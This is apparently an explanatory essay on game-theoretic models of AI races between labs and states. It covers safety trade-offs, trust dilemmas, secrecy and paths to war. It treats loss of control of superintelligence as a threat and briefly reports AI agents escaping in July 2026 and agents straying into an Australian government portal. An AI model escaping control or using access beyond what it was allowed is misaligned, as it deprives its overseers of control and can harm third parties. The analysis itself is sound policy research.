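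Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk either. If capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own, a larger field makes it less likely that all of them are weak. At *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that it would usually help to merge teams, build trust between them, and favour research methods that reward haste less. They also saw some use in secrecy, though they admitted it could make trust harder to build.

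### When the better team can lose

The highest score always wins in the 2013 model. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, replaced this rule with a lottery between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* is decisiveness, or how reliably a better score brings victory. A state that is 0.2 points ahead wins 55% of the time at *m* = 1 and 88% of the time at *m* = 10. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's victory becomes certain, as in the 2013 model.

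More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a state gains little by cutting safety when luck largely decides who wins. Decisiveness (*m*) also determines whether publishing capabilities does harm. In one set of simulations, with *e* = 0.9 and *μ* = 1.44, publication made the race safer when *m* was below about 6 and more dangerous when it was above. The information hazard therefore depends on both sides believing that a small lead will almost certainly bring victory. The model also assumes that states cannot change their research capability during the race.

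Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their results with the missile race between the United States and the Soviet Union. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The American air force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had produced more than 1,000. This example supports the idea that a state will hurry if it thinks it is behind, but it provides little evidence of how carefully the state built its missiles.

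The atomic bomb is a better test because some of its makers feared a disaster that would affect everyone. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues' calculations showed that this was improbable, but some of them stayed worried until the first test in 1945. Fear of a German bomb helped push the project forward, but as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, the project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. Fear of Germany therefore explains the project's early haste better than it explains the later risks.

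### The laggard's gamble

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models a race that unfolds over time. Two states start with different amounts of technical knowledge and may learn more in each period. They can wait, or deploy the most powerful version of the technology they know how to build. A state that knows enough can also deploy a weaker version, which is safer because the state understands it better. A deployment can win the race, fail harmlessly or cause a disaster. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can win without any risk, so both states have a reason to wait.

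A simple example shows why a laggard might deploy a risky technology rather than wait. Suppose that winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, and that the laggard is sure to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 40% chance of winning, a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of losing without one. Waiting is worth −*e* and deploying is worth −0.1 − 0.5*e*, so the laggard will gamble if *e* is above 0.2. With a 5% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, it would gamble only if *e* were above about 0.67.

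In the full model, a laggard gambles if it is both hostile and fairly capable. Catching up then makes the race safer, because the laggard can get the same performance from a version it understands better. If enmity is moderate or the laggard's technology is poor, it waits, and catching up makes the race more dangerous. So a close race is not always the most dangerous kind, unlike in the 2013 model with public information.

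Stafford and colleagues also found that safety research can backfire. In one of their examples, both states always deploy their most powerful versions of the technology if each attempt has less than about a 17% risk of disaster. Between about 17% and 20%, the state that is behind waits, and above that neither state uses its most powerful version. Research that lowered the risk of an attempt from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, although much larger improvements would reduce the danger again.

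These results depend on the assumption that a state that is behind can still win in one stroke. Stafford and colleagues expect the race to be quite different if it ends only when the laggard gives up. They also warn other countries against helping one side or hindering the other just because the model suggests a wider or narrower gap would be safer.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of players race by choosing repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved a player one and a half steps and paid more right away, but raised that player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers expected players to be more cautious when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no significant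 difference. Players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices.

Players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind. This is weak support for the idea that laggards gamble. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being behind was statistically significant in only one of their two most complete analyses. A setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about a disaster that would affect everyone.

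### The prize and the shared danger

Companies may hurry because they want to win, or because they bear only part of the danger they create. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. In Gan's main example, three competing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, with a 75% risk of catastrophe on the way. If a common rule limited the compute each lab used to make AI more capable to the level that was best for the labs jointly, the same progress would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 4.1%. Gan attributes about 65% of the difference in risk to the competition to win, and the rest to each lab bearing only part of the danger.

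Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the prize just high enough for labs to race at the assumed speed. The figures are therefore useful mainly for comparing policies within the model, not as evidence of how dangerous real labs are or how much they care about winning. In the model, making every lab spend a quarter of its compute on safety would lower the risk only from 75% to about 54%, because the labs would still race.

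In Gan's model, each lab also races harder when there are more labs. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn studied the same question in a working paper that the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) publicised in June. According to Gan's summary, they find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes towards speed.

Gan finds that if every lab published its discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, and all of them would slow to the pace of the common rule. This appears to contradict the information hazard, but the two results rest on different assumptions. Gan assumes that a team can use its rival's work, while in the 2013 model it can only know its rival's capability. Real labs publish late and keep much of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish, so actual openness would have a weaker effect than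 in Gan's model.

Fudenberg and Koh's result against secrecy comes from a model in which firms repeatedly choose how fast to go and can respond to what they see, whereas the teams in the 2013 model choose only once. A lab that announces it has nearly caught up may therefore frighten the leader into cutting safety, while regular reports might reassure both that neither is secretly speeding up.

### Does caution always slow a developer down?

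All this matters only if precautions take time. Rendall and colleagues write that AGI is faster and easier to develop without regard for safety. Companies have weakened their safety promises, which suggests that their managers agree. Governments have also traded safety for speed. Stafford and colleagues mention that when the American military moved quickly from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people.

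But carelessness can also slow a team down. OpenAI had to pause some of its training after its agents escaped in July 2026. The 2013 model leaves out such delays, because in it a team that skips precautions either finishes sooner without trouble or causes a disaster for everyone.

Safety may also help a product sell. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that as AI makes work cheap to produce, companies will compete more on whether customers can trust the results. It notes that early AI products did best where people could check the output within seconds, as with chat and short code. The paper does not measure whether safer companies earn more.

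Suppose that, in the 2013 model, extra sales and investment make up for half the ground a team loses by being careful. Its score is then *c* − *s*/2, and the formula for teams without information becomes *s* = 2*μ*/(*en*). With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, five teams would each choose a safety level of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the risk would fall from 60% to 20%.

This works only for precautions that customers can see and are willing to pay for, and customers see little of how a lab handles an unreleased model. Catalini and colleagues themselves expect companies to deploy AI agents they cannot check, because the companies keep the profits while others bear much of the risk.

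### A race without a finishing line

In most of these models, the contest ends as soon as one side succeeds, but real competition between countries may have no such end. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that America's contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. Unlike the teams in the 2013 model, companies earn money from weaker systems along the way and can add precautions when their systems become more dangerous.

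Removing the single finish line can make a race safer. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *Modelling the Safety and Surveillance of the AI Race*, found that competitors gain by ignoring safety when the finish is near, but that a distant finish gives them time to reward one another's caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which has no finish, firms earn profits continuously until a disaster ends everyone's profits, and mutual restraint is stable under some conditions.

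But a series of dangerous steps can also be worse than one. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider a race in which the loser runs risky tests too, so safety depends on both sides. If both sides' precautions matter equally, the winner's own provide only half of the protection, so it has less reason to take them. Suppose two states don't know their capabilities, with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, and the higher score always wins. Both chose complete safety when only the winner's precautions counted, but if the loser's count equally, both choose a safety level of 0.5 and the risk of disaster rises from 0 to 50%.

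So far, no lead in AI has ended the competition, as the strong models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI show. This is good evidence that the race to build today's products has no single finish line, but weaker evidence about AI that could improve itself quickly, because nobody has yet built a system that could turn a lead of a few months into a permanent one.

### When disaster is worse than defeat

A government might badly want to win and still fear a disaster far more than losing. The 2013 model can represent this with a low *e*. Suppose that winning is worth 10 points more than losing, and losing is worth 90 points more than a disaster. Winning is then worth 100 points more than a disaster, and *e* is 10/100, or 0.1. With five teams and *μ* = 2, the risk of disaster is 0 with no information, 0.03 with private information and 0.12 with public information, compared with 0.60 or more when *e*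 is 1.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes the opposite. In its model, the first country to achieve AGI effectively ends the second's independence, so rivals who consider losing infinitely bad will dismantle their safeguards even though a catastrophe would hurt them all. The conclusion follows if losing is that bad, but the evidence for this is thin. The paper cites safety researchers who resigned from OpenAI in 2024 because they thought commercial deadlines were taking precedence over safety, but their complaint about a company's priorities shows little about how much governments fear defeat.

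Trump and Xi have both said that AI needs watching or controlling, but neither has said how large a risk of catastrophe he would accept to avoid coming second, and they may not know themselves.

One very cautious competitor would not be enough to make a race safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues extended their model to states that fear disaster to different degrees, and found that a cautious state takes fewer precautions when racing a reckless rival than when racing another cautious state. They suggest that democracies may be more cautious, but did not test this for AI. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most such projects will never come near the frontier, but one that did could push more careful developers to take risks they would otherwise refuse.

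## When self-interest favours holding back

Several researchers argue that a government that cared only about its own country's security would often prefer to hold back if its rival did too. People who think a race is unavoidable usually have a prisoner's dilemma in mind, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. If the researchers are right, the race could end without either side acting against its own interests, but each would have to believe that the other would hold back.

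### Why a bigger prize means a bigger danger

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts the main assumptions behind racing and argues that they are reasons not to race. Supporters of a race believe superintelligence could overpower any country's armed forces, including those with nuclear weapons. In that case, China would have good reason to attack an American project before it succeeded. A system that strong could also defeat the country that built it, if that country lost control of it.

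The advantage would probably be this large only if AI improved very quickly. But fast progress also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system, so winning would be most dangerous under the same conditions that make it most valuable.

Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American victory might therefore end American democracy. This is a good reason for citizens to oppose a race, but a president who expected to be one of those few people might see it as a reason to go faster.

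In this version of the trust dilemma, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 1 + *p*. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is above one ninth, compared with one half in the trust dilemma described earlier. The more states prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less they need to trust each other, so the less reliable their inspections have to be.

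Katzke and Futerman also describe a case in which a rational state would race. Suppose America thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20% chance China will build one if America doesn't. If America considers Chinese domination as bad as loss of control, it will race, because racing carries the smaller risk. It would hold back if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%, or if it thought loss of control much worse than Chinese domination. The physicist Arthur Compton made a similar judgment when he discussed whether the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said that even slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of mankind.

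### How decisive would winning be?

States have less reason to race if the winner could not dominate the loser. *Against racing to AGI* gives several reasons to doubt that it could. AI might improve in many small steps, so that a system at level 30 could defeat one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Each further advance may also take more resources than catching up, especially if followers can copy the leader through distillation. A rival could also steal the leader's model. Observers generally put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level scale of cybersecurity, where only level 5 keeps out the most determined states.

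Better AI would also have to be turned into better weapons. Military strength depends largely on having many drones, missiles and other weapons, which take factories time to build. Some analysts fear that superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear submarines or build a perfect missile defence. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection published by the American research organisation RAND, that countermeasures could defeat such methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome.

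The main argument against holding back is that AI could speed up its own development. More than half of the experts in a 2023 survey thought there was at least an even chance that technology would advance over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. At that speed, a lead of a few months could become very large. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such rapid progress would make loss of control more likely, in which case no country would have the advantage. This reply will persuade only people who already take loss of control seriously.

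Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum apply these doubts to a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, mutual racing 2 and holding back alone 0. They lower mutual racing to 1 because a race is dangerous, and racing alone to 3 because victory may not be decisive. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice.

That is a small improvement. In the new table, a state that is certain of its rival's restraint gets 3 whether it races or not. If it has any doubt, it should still race, because it gets 1 instead of 0 if the rival races. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention in a footnote that human extinction might be much worse than a rival's victory, and the table leaves this out. If including it pushed the value of racing alone even slightly below 3, the table would become a trust dilemma.

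### The case for racing

People can support racing without being sure that victory would be decisive. Permanent domination by an authoritarian state would be so bad that even a modest chance of it might justify great risks. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also fears authoritarian domination, calls hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful", as quoted in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disagrees with him.

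Racing could have other benefits. If AI can cure diseases and make people richer, every year of delay leaves people sicker and poorer than they could have been. Safety researchers need powerful models to study, and may soon need them as assistants. A country with a comfortable lead could also slow down near the end to take precautions and still finish first, which a country in second place could not.

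Katzke and Futerman doubt that such a lead would last. If China thought it was losing badly, it would have reason to attack or sabotage the American project, and if it thought it could still win, the race would be too close for America to slow down safely. In reply to the point about safety research, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models. Tests for dangerous behaviour do little good if a developer would lose too much by stopping when a model fails them. And even an AI that did exactly what its owners wanted would not prevent a coup or a war.

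These are good replies, but they don't settle what a government should do if its rival is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic, partly because a state that holds back makes its rival less likely to race. This is a strong argument against starting a race, but it is less helpful to a government that believes its rival has already started one.

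### Four possible outcomes

The dispute is partly about how large the dangers and the prize are. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a paper that has not been through peer review, calculate how large they would have to be for two states to pause. Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause, and the result depends on four quantities:

- the capability gap, *Δ*, which is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard;
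- the winner's advantage, *W*, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, *C*;
- technological uncertainty, *σ* (sigma), which makes the winner harder to predict.

A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, and a catastrophe is worth −*C*. If *W* = 1 and *C* = 2, a safe loss is worth 0 and a catastrophe is worth −2, so a catastrophe is twice as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

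When both states make the same choice, the frontrunner wins with probability 1/[1 + exp(−*Δ*/*σ*)]. A state that pauses takes every precaution, so its superintelligence is certain to be safe. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe if it wins, but gains 0.15 on a rival that pauses, measured on the same scale as the capability gap.

Let *q* be a state's chance of winning when both make the same choice. If its rival pauses, the state does best to pause too when

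*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)[1 − exp(−0.15/*σ*)](1 − *q*) − 1

If its rival races, it does best to pause when

*C* ≥ (0.85*W*/0.15)[exp(0.15/*σ*) − 1](1 − *q*) − 1

If two equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 both pause, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time, for an expected payoff of 0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15*C*). This falls to 0.5 when *C* is about 1.6, so above that level neither state wants to break a mutual pause. But if one state is already racing, the other will pause only if *C* is at least 8.9. The states are therefore in a trust dilemma when *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9.

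The formulas give these ranges of *C* for three sizes of lead:

| Frontrunner's lead | Both race | Trust dilemma | Only the laggard races | Both pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Never | Above 8.9 |
| 0.1 | Below 2.8 | 2.8 to 4.3 | Never | Above 4.3 |
| 0.2 | Below 1.4 | Never | 1.4 to 3.6 | Above 3.6 |

With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner can pause and still have a 62% chance of beating a laggard that races, so it pauses at a fairly low *C*. If the frontrunner pauses, the laggard can raise its own chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing, so it must fear a catastrophe more than the frontrunner does before it will pause.

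A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If *W* falls from 1 to 0.7, the thresholds for two equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. A promise to share the benefits of AI could have this effect if the loser believed it. More uncertainty also helps, because it makes cutting corners less likely to bring victory. With *W* at 1, raising *σ* from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

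Both thresholds depend on *W*/(1 + *C*), which is the same quantity as enmity in the 2013 model. It is the difference between winning and losing divided by the difference between winning and catastrophe. A government with an enmity of 0.1, like the one in the earlier example, has a *C* of 9 if *W* is 1. When *σ* is 0.1, it would pause no matter what an equal rival did. A government that thinks defeat is as bad as a catastrophe has a *C* of 0 and would race.

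The model favours pausing by assuming that when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. In reality, a pause might end before anyone had learned how to make superintelligence safe. The uncertainty in the model is only about who will win, although Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all.

The results also depend on the assumed 15% risk from racing. If that risk were 30%, the thresholds for equal states with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1 would be 0.6 and 21.3. A mutual pause would be easier to keep, but a race would be much harder to leave, because the model assumes that a state taking more risk also gains more speed.

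Other researchers have found that the game can change with the circumstances. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, allow for the money that states earn from AI along the way, their beliefs about its costs and when they expect AGI. According to Roussel and colleagues, this lets one model cover both the prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds that accumulating dangers could create the conditions for states to cooperate against the spread of AGI.

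### When two companies would slow down

Real developers can change speed and respond to each other. Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing) at every moment. Safety, meaning the level of AI that researchers and institutions can handle, advances at a fixed speed *g*. Only when the more capable firm is above that level do both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good.

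A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrink at a rate *β* as its rival's does. If both race, their profits grow by *α* − *β* a year. If both keep pace with safety, they grow by only *g*(*α* − *β*). Suppose that the yearly hazard, *λ* (roughly, the chance of disaster in a year), is constant whenever capability is above the safety level. Starting level with each other and with safety, both firms do better by pacing if

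*λ* > (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*)

For example, if safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and *α* − *β* is 0.04, profits grow by 4% a year in a race and 2% with pacing. Pacing is better for both firms once the hazard is above 0.02, or about 2% a year. This is a low threshold for firms that consider only their own profits, and it would be lower if they also cared about the harm to everyone else.

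But racing is still an equilibrium just above 2%. A leader that slows down alone gives up some of its own growth while its rival keeps racing, which is worthwhile only if *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*. If *α* is 0.10 and *β* is 0.06, that threshold is 5%. Between 2% and 5%, racing and pacing are both equilibria, much as in a trust dilemma. Each firm can help sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up.

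Faster safety research lowers both thresholds. With *g* at 0.8, they would be 0.8% and 2%. In Stafford and colleagues' model, by contrast, safety research could encourage states to take more risks. Fudenberg and Koh's result also depends on the firms slowing down early enough. If capability is already far above the safety level, the leader does better to keep racing than to wait for safety to catch up.

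### How secrecy undermines pacing

A firm may use a new model internally for months before anyone else sees it. If this delay is *L* years and pacing is *g* times as fast as racing, a firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a lead worth *L*(1 − *g*) years of racing before the rival can react. With *g* = 0.5, a year of secrecy gives it a lead worth half a year of racing. The rival can then race too, but it cannot eliminate that lead.

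The more clearly pacing beats racing, the longer the delay it can survive before firms see each other's work. With the same growth figures and a discount rate of 10%, pacing survives a delay of about 4.8 years if the hazard is 3%, but only about five months if the hazard is 2.1%, just above the threshold. If the hazard is above 5%, pacing survives any delay, and if it is below 2%, the firms will not pace even if they see each other's work immediately.

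These figures leave out any harm a hidden model does before its release, although the Hugging Face attack showed that such harm is possible. Outside evaluators who reported on internal progress would shorten the delay.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. States keep larger secrets and have less access to each other's laboratories, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) studies whether each could react in time if the other broke a pause.

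### Do leaders see the danger?

None of this will restrain a leader who thinks the risk is negligible. Roussel and colleagues based their 15% figure on surveys of researchers. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of a disaster such as permanent loss of human control. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31%. Typical forecasts of the chance of human extinction are around 5%. These estimates concern advanced AI in general, so they don't show how much of the risk comes from racing.

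Many Americans are worried too. Roussel and colleagues cite a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction. In October 2025 a poll by the Future of Life Institute found that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it was shown to be safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such a ban, and two of the Roussel paper's co-authors are affiliated with it, but other pollsters have found similar levels of concern. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* cites two other polls, though its author had an AI agent look up the figures. In a Pew poll of February 2026, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly. In a Yahoo News/YouGov poll of October 2025, 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would someday destroy humanity.

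All these polls predate the accidents of July 2026, so concern may have grown since. They also cover only Americans, so they cannot show what people in China think. None measures *C*, how bad a disaster would be compared with losing to a rival. Someone could think extinction fairly likely and still want to race because they expect China to build superintelligence anyway.

Roussel and colleagues also cite government actions. In 2023 Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, and 28 countries signed a declaration at Bletchley Park that warned of catastrophic risks. The next year, 11 countries and the EU agreed to form a network of safety institutes. But official concern can fall, as Trump's reversal of Biden's policy shows.

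We can't tell which game Trump and Xi are in from what they have said about the dangers of AI. Trump's remarks about winning suggest he thinks the winner's advantage is large. He would favour a pause only if he also thought a catastrophe would be much worse than coming second. The Chinese government's refusal to slow down suggests that it thinks the danger is manageable, or that it doesn't trust the Americans to stop.

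### Divided governments and uncertain numbers

Both models treat each competitor as a single player, but a government has to deal with elections, companies and rival officials. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president faces an election every four years. A pause might make the country safer in ten years but lose the president the next election if it hurts the economy. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this kind of impatience makes pacing less attractive if danger grows as capability moves further above the safety level, because impatient competitors care less about the higher risks that come later.

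Politics can also favour holding back, since voters who fear AI can punish politicians who race. A government can hold back without everyone's agreement if it has enough power over its own companies to make them comply, for example through fines that make racing unprofitable. The US government showed some of that power when it kept Anthropic's models off the market for weeks. It is harder to get the people who control the government to want a pause.

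Two states may also disagree about the danger. Roussel and colleagues give both states the same *C*. Suppose instead that two equally capable states have *C* values of 9 and 1, with *W* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1. The first will pause whatever happens, and the second will race. A campaign that persuaded only one government of the danger could therefore leave it vulnerable to the other. Evidence that both governments believed would be much more useful.

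Nobody knows the true values of these numbers, and small changes in them can change what a state should do. If *C* is 3 and *W* is 1, two equal states are in a trust dilemma when *σ* is 0.1, but when *σ* is 0.2 each should pause whatever the other does. Nobody can therefore prove from the models that America or China should pause now. But the claim that self-interest forces them to race also depends on guesses about these numbers, and it is false under many plausible ones.

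One response is to look for policies that would help in either game. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster instead of trying to win the race or slow it down. The country would make its AI systems and infrastructure more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces.

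Such defences would also make it less dangerous to hold back alone. In Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma, raising the payoff for holding back alone from 0 to 0.5 would lower the trust a state needs in order to hold back from one ninth to one seventeenth. But a rival might mistake new military defences for preparations to attack.

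## How rivalry could turn into sabotage or war

A state that prepares to defend itself can frighten its rival without meaning to, and the rival's response then frightens it in turn. In 1978 the American political scientist Robert Jervis explained that the severity of this security dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether each side can tell the other's defensive weapons from its offensive ones. The dilemma is worst when attack has the advantage and all weapons look alike, because a state that only wants to be safe then has to arm itself as an aggressor would. Both states can protect themselves without alarming each other if defence has the advantage and defensive weapons are easy to recognise, as a fortress is.

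Governments can rarely tell what a rival's AI is for. In Perry World House's collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that the civilian and military uses of AI are often functionally identical. A model that finds software flaws can help a bank repair its systems or help an army break into someone else's, and the data centre looks the same from outside either way.

It is less clear whether AI favours attack. James Fearon guesses in the same collection that it would help defenders on the battlefield, because attacking troops have to cross ground that defenders can cover with better sensors and weapons. In cyber operations, an AI that was good at breaking in would presumably also be good at finding intruders. But a government that expected its rival to build a system capable of overpowering every existing defence would still have a reason to act before the system was finished.

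### Why a sincere promise may not help

Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so two states ought to prefer a deal. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the website LessWrong, gives the example of a country with an 80% chance of beating its neighbour. If the neighbour gave up roughly 80% of what they were disputing, both would avoid those losses.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states might fight. States hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms, so each may misjudge the other. They may also be unable to make believable promises about what they will do later, which is the commitment problem. The LessWrong essay describes the commitment problem as the greater danger in the years before one state builds superintelligence.

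Suppose one state, the leader, is two years from building a decisive AI system. It and its rival are disputing something worth 20 points during those two years and 100 points afterwards. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning all 120 points, and each loses 20 points from the damage of the war.

- If the rival attacks now, it can expect 0.5 × 120 − 20 = 40 points, and so can the leader.
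- If they divide everything evenly and keep to the agreement, each gets 60.
- If the rival waits and the leader then breaks the agreement, the rival gets nothing after the first two years. The most it can have received by then is 20.

Both states prefer the even division to a war. But once the leader has its AI, it can take the remaining 100 points at no risk, and no court can stop it. The rival therefore expects at most 20 points from waiting, compared with 40 from attacking, so it attacks. Even if the leader sincerely intends to keep the even division, the rival has to worry about what the leader's next government will want.

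The rival would hold back instead of attacking under either of two modest changes to the numbers. Its nuclear weapons might still secure it 30 of the later points, which would make waiting worth up to 50. Or it might have only a 30% chance of winning a war now, which would make attacking worth 16.

The rival may also doubt that the AI will be decisive. Let *b* be the probability it assigns to the AI being decisive, and suppose that otherwise the two states will divide the later points evenly. Waiting is then worth up to 20 + 50(1 − *b*), so the rival attacks only if *b* is above 0.6.

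Powell (2006) argues that the same basic mechanism explains preventive wars, surprise attacks and disputes over things that affect future bargaining power, such as Czechoslovakia in 1938. Advanced chips are a modern example, because a state that lets its rival have them may face a stronger rival in the next dispute.

An advantage from striking first can also make peace harder to keep. In Fearon's model, each side must get at least as much from peace as it could expect from attacking. Suppose that whoever attacks first wins 65% of the time, and that each side's losses from war equal a tenth of what is at stake. Each side then needs at least 55% of the total to keep the peace, and no division can give both that much. If the first attacker won only 55% of the time, any division that gave each side at least 45% would work.

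Fearon doubted that the extreme case was common. Even in July 1914, when European leaders thought striking first was a great advantage, they did not conclude that war was inevitable no matter what diplomats agreed to. He thought preventive motives had been more common, and quoted the historian A.J.P. Taylor's view that every war between great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war.

Karl Mueller of RAND, in the Perry World House collection, also thinks preventive attack is the most relevant path from an AI race to war. The leading state might attack too. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, discuss wars to secure the advantages of AGI as well as wars to deny them to a rival.

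But Mueller points out that China might not want to attack. Its leaders could let Americans make the expensive discoveries and then copy them, expecting to put them to better use. An attack would cut off the research they hoped to copy. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

### What each side believes

In the example, *b* is only a belief, and it can lead to war even if it is wrong. Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders think AI can do than on what it can do.

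Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that talk of a race was dangerous even if nobody was racing, because it encourages governments to cut corners and see foreign progress as a threat, and makes cooperation look naive. *Killer Apps* (2019), from the American defence think tank CNAS, also warned that the arms-race narrative introduced risks of its own. When Trump says that "whoever wins SI wins", a Chinese analyst who takes him literally has to raise *b*.

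These arguments describe how rhetoric could affect policy, but they don't measure how much it does. The United States and China would still compete over chips if officials stopped using the word "race", but each might more easily believe that the other would accept less than total victory.

Secrecy also causes misjudgements. Before Japan attacked Russia in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win a war, so they made no real concessions. Japan's chief of staff thought his country had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence but could not use it to change Russian minds. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work. A state with a powerful AI for cyber operations has the same difficulty proving its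 strength, because a demonstration would show its rival which vulnerabilities to repair.

Researchers disagree about whether a slower race would be safer. In the Perry World House collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage, by contrast, argues that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Kreps's solution depends on openness, but a government in a close race has strong reasons to keep its progress secret.

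### Machine speed and nuclear weapons

A crisis could also escalate before anyone has decided to fight. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the American think tank CSIS, discusses fears of "flash wars", in which autonomous weapons react to one another faster than people can intervene. Military planners might also rely on advice from AI systems whose reasoning they cannot inspect. The understanding on human control that Trump and Xi reached in November 2026 may reduce this danger, but it covers only major military action, and a crisis could begin with something smaller.

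RAND ran an exercise four times with different participants, who played senior American officials advising the president after a massive cyberattack. They had to recommend a response while the government was still struggling to identify the attacker. If AI agents accidentally entered a Chinese military network, as some did the Australian government portal in 2026, Beijing might mistake the accident for an American attack.

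The most dangerous misunderstanding would concern nuclear weapons. A nuclear power is hard to coerce because it can retaliate after an attack. If its leaders thought an AI-equipped enemy could soon destroy all its weapons at once, they might feel they had to use them first.

Fearon thinks such a disarming attack is very unlikely to work. If an attacker has to destroy 60 targets, such as submarines and mobile launchers, and has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, it will destroy all 60 only about 55% of the time. The attacker also cannot rehearse the whole operation, and the defender can add decoys, move its weapons at random and disconnect its control systems from outside networks.

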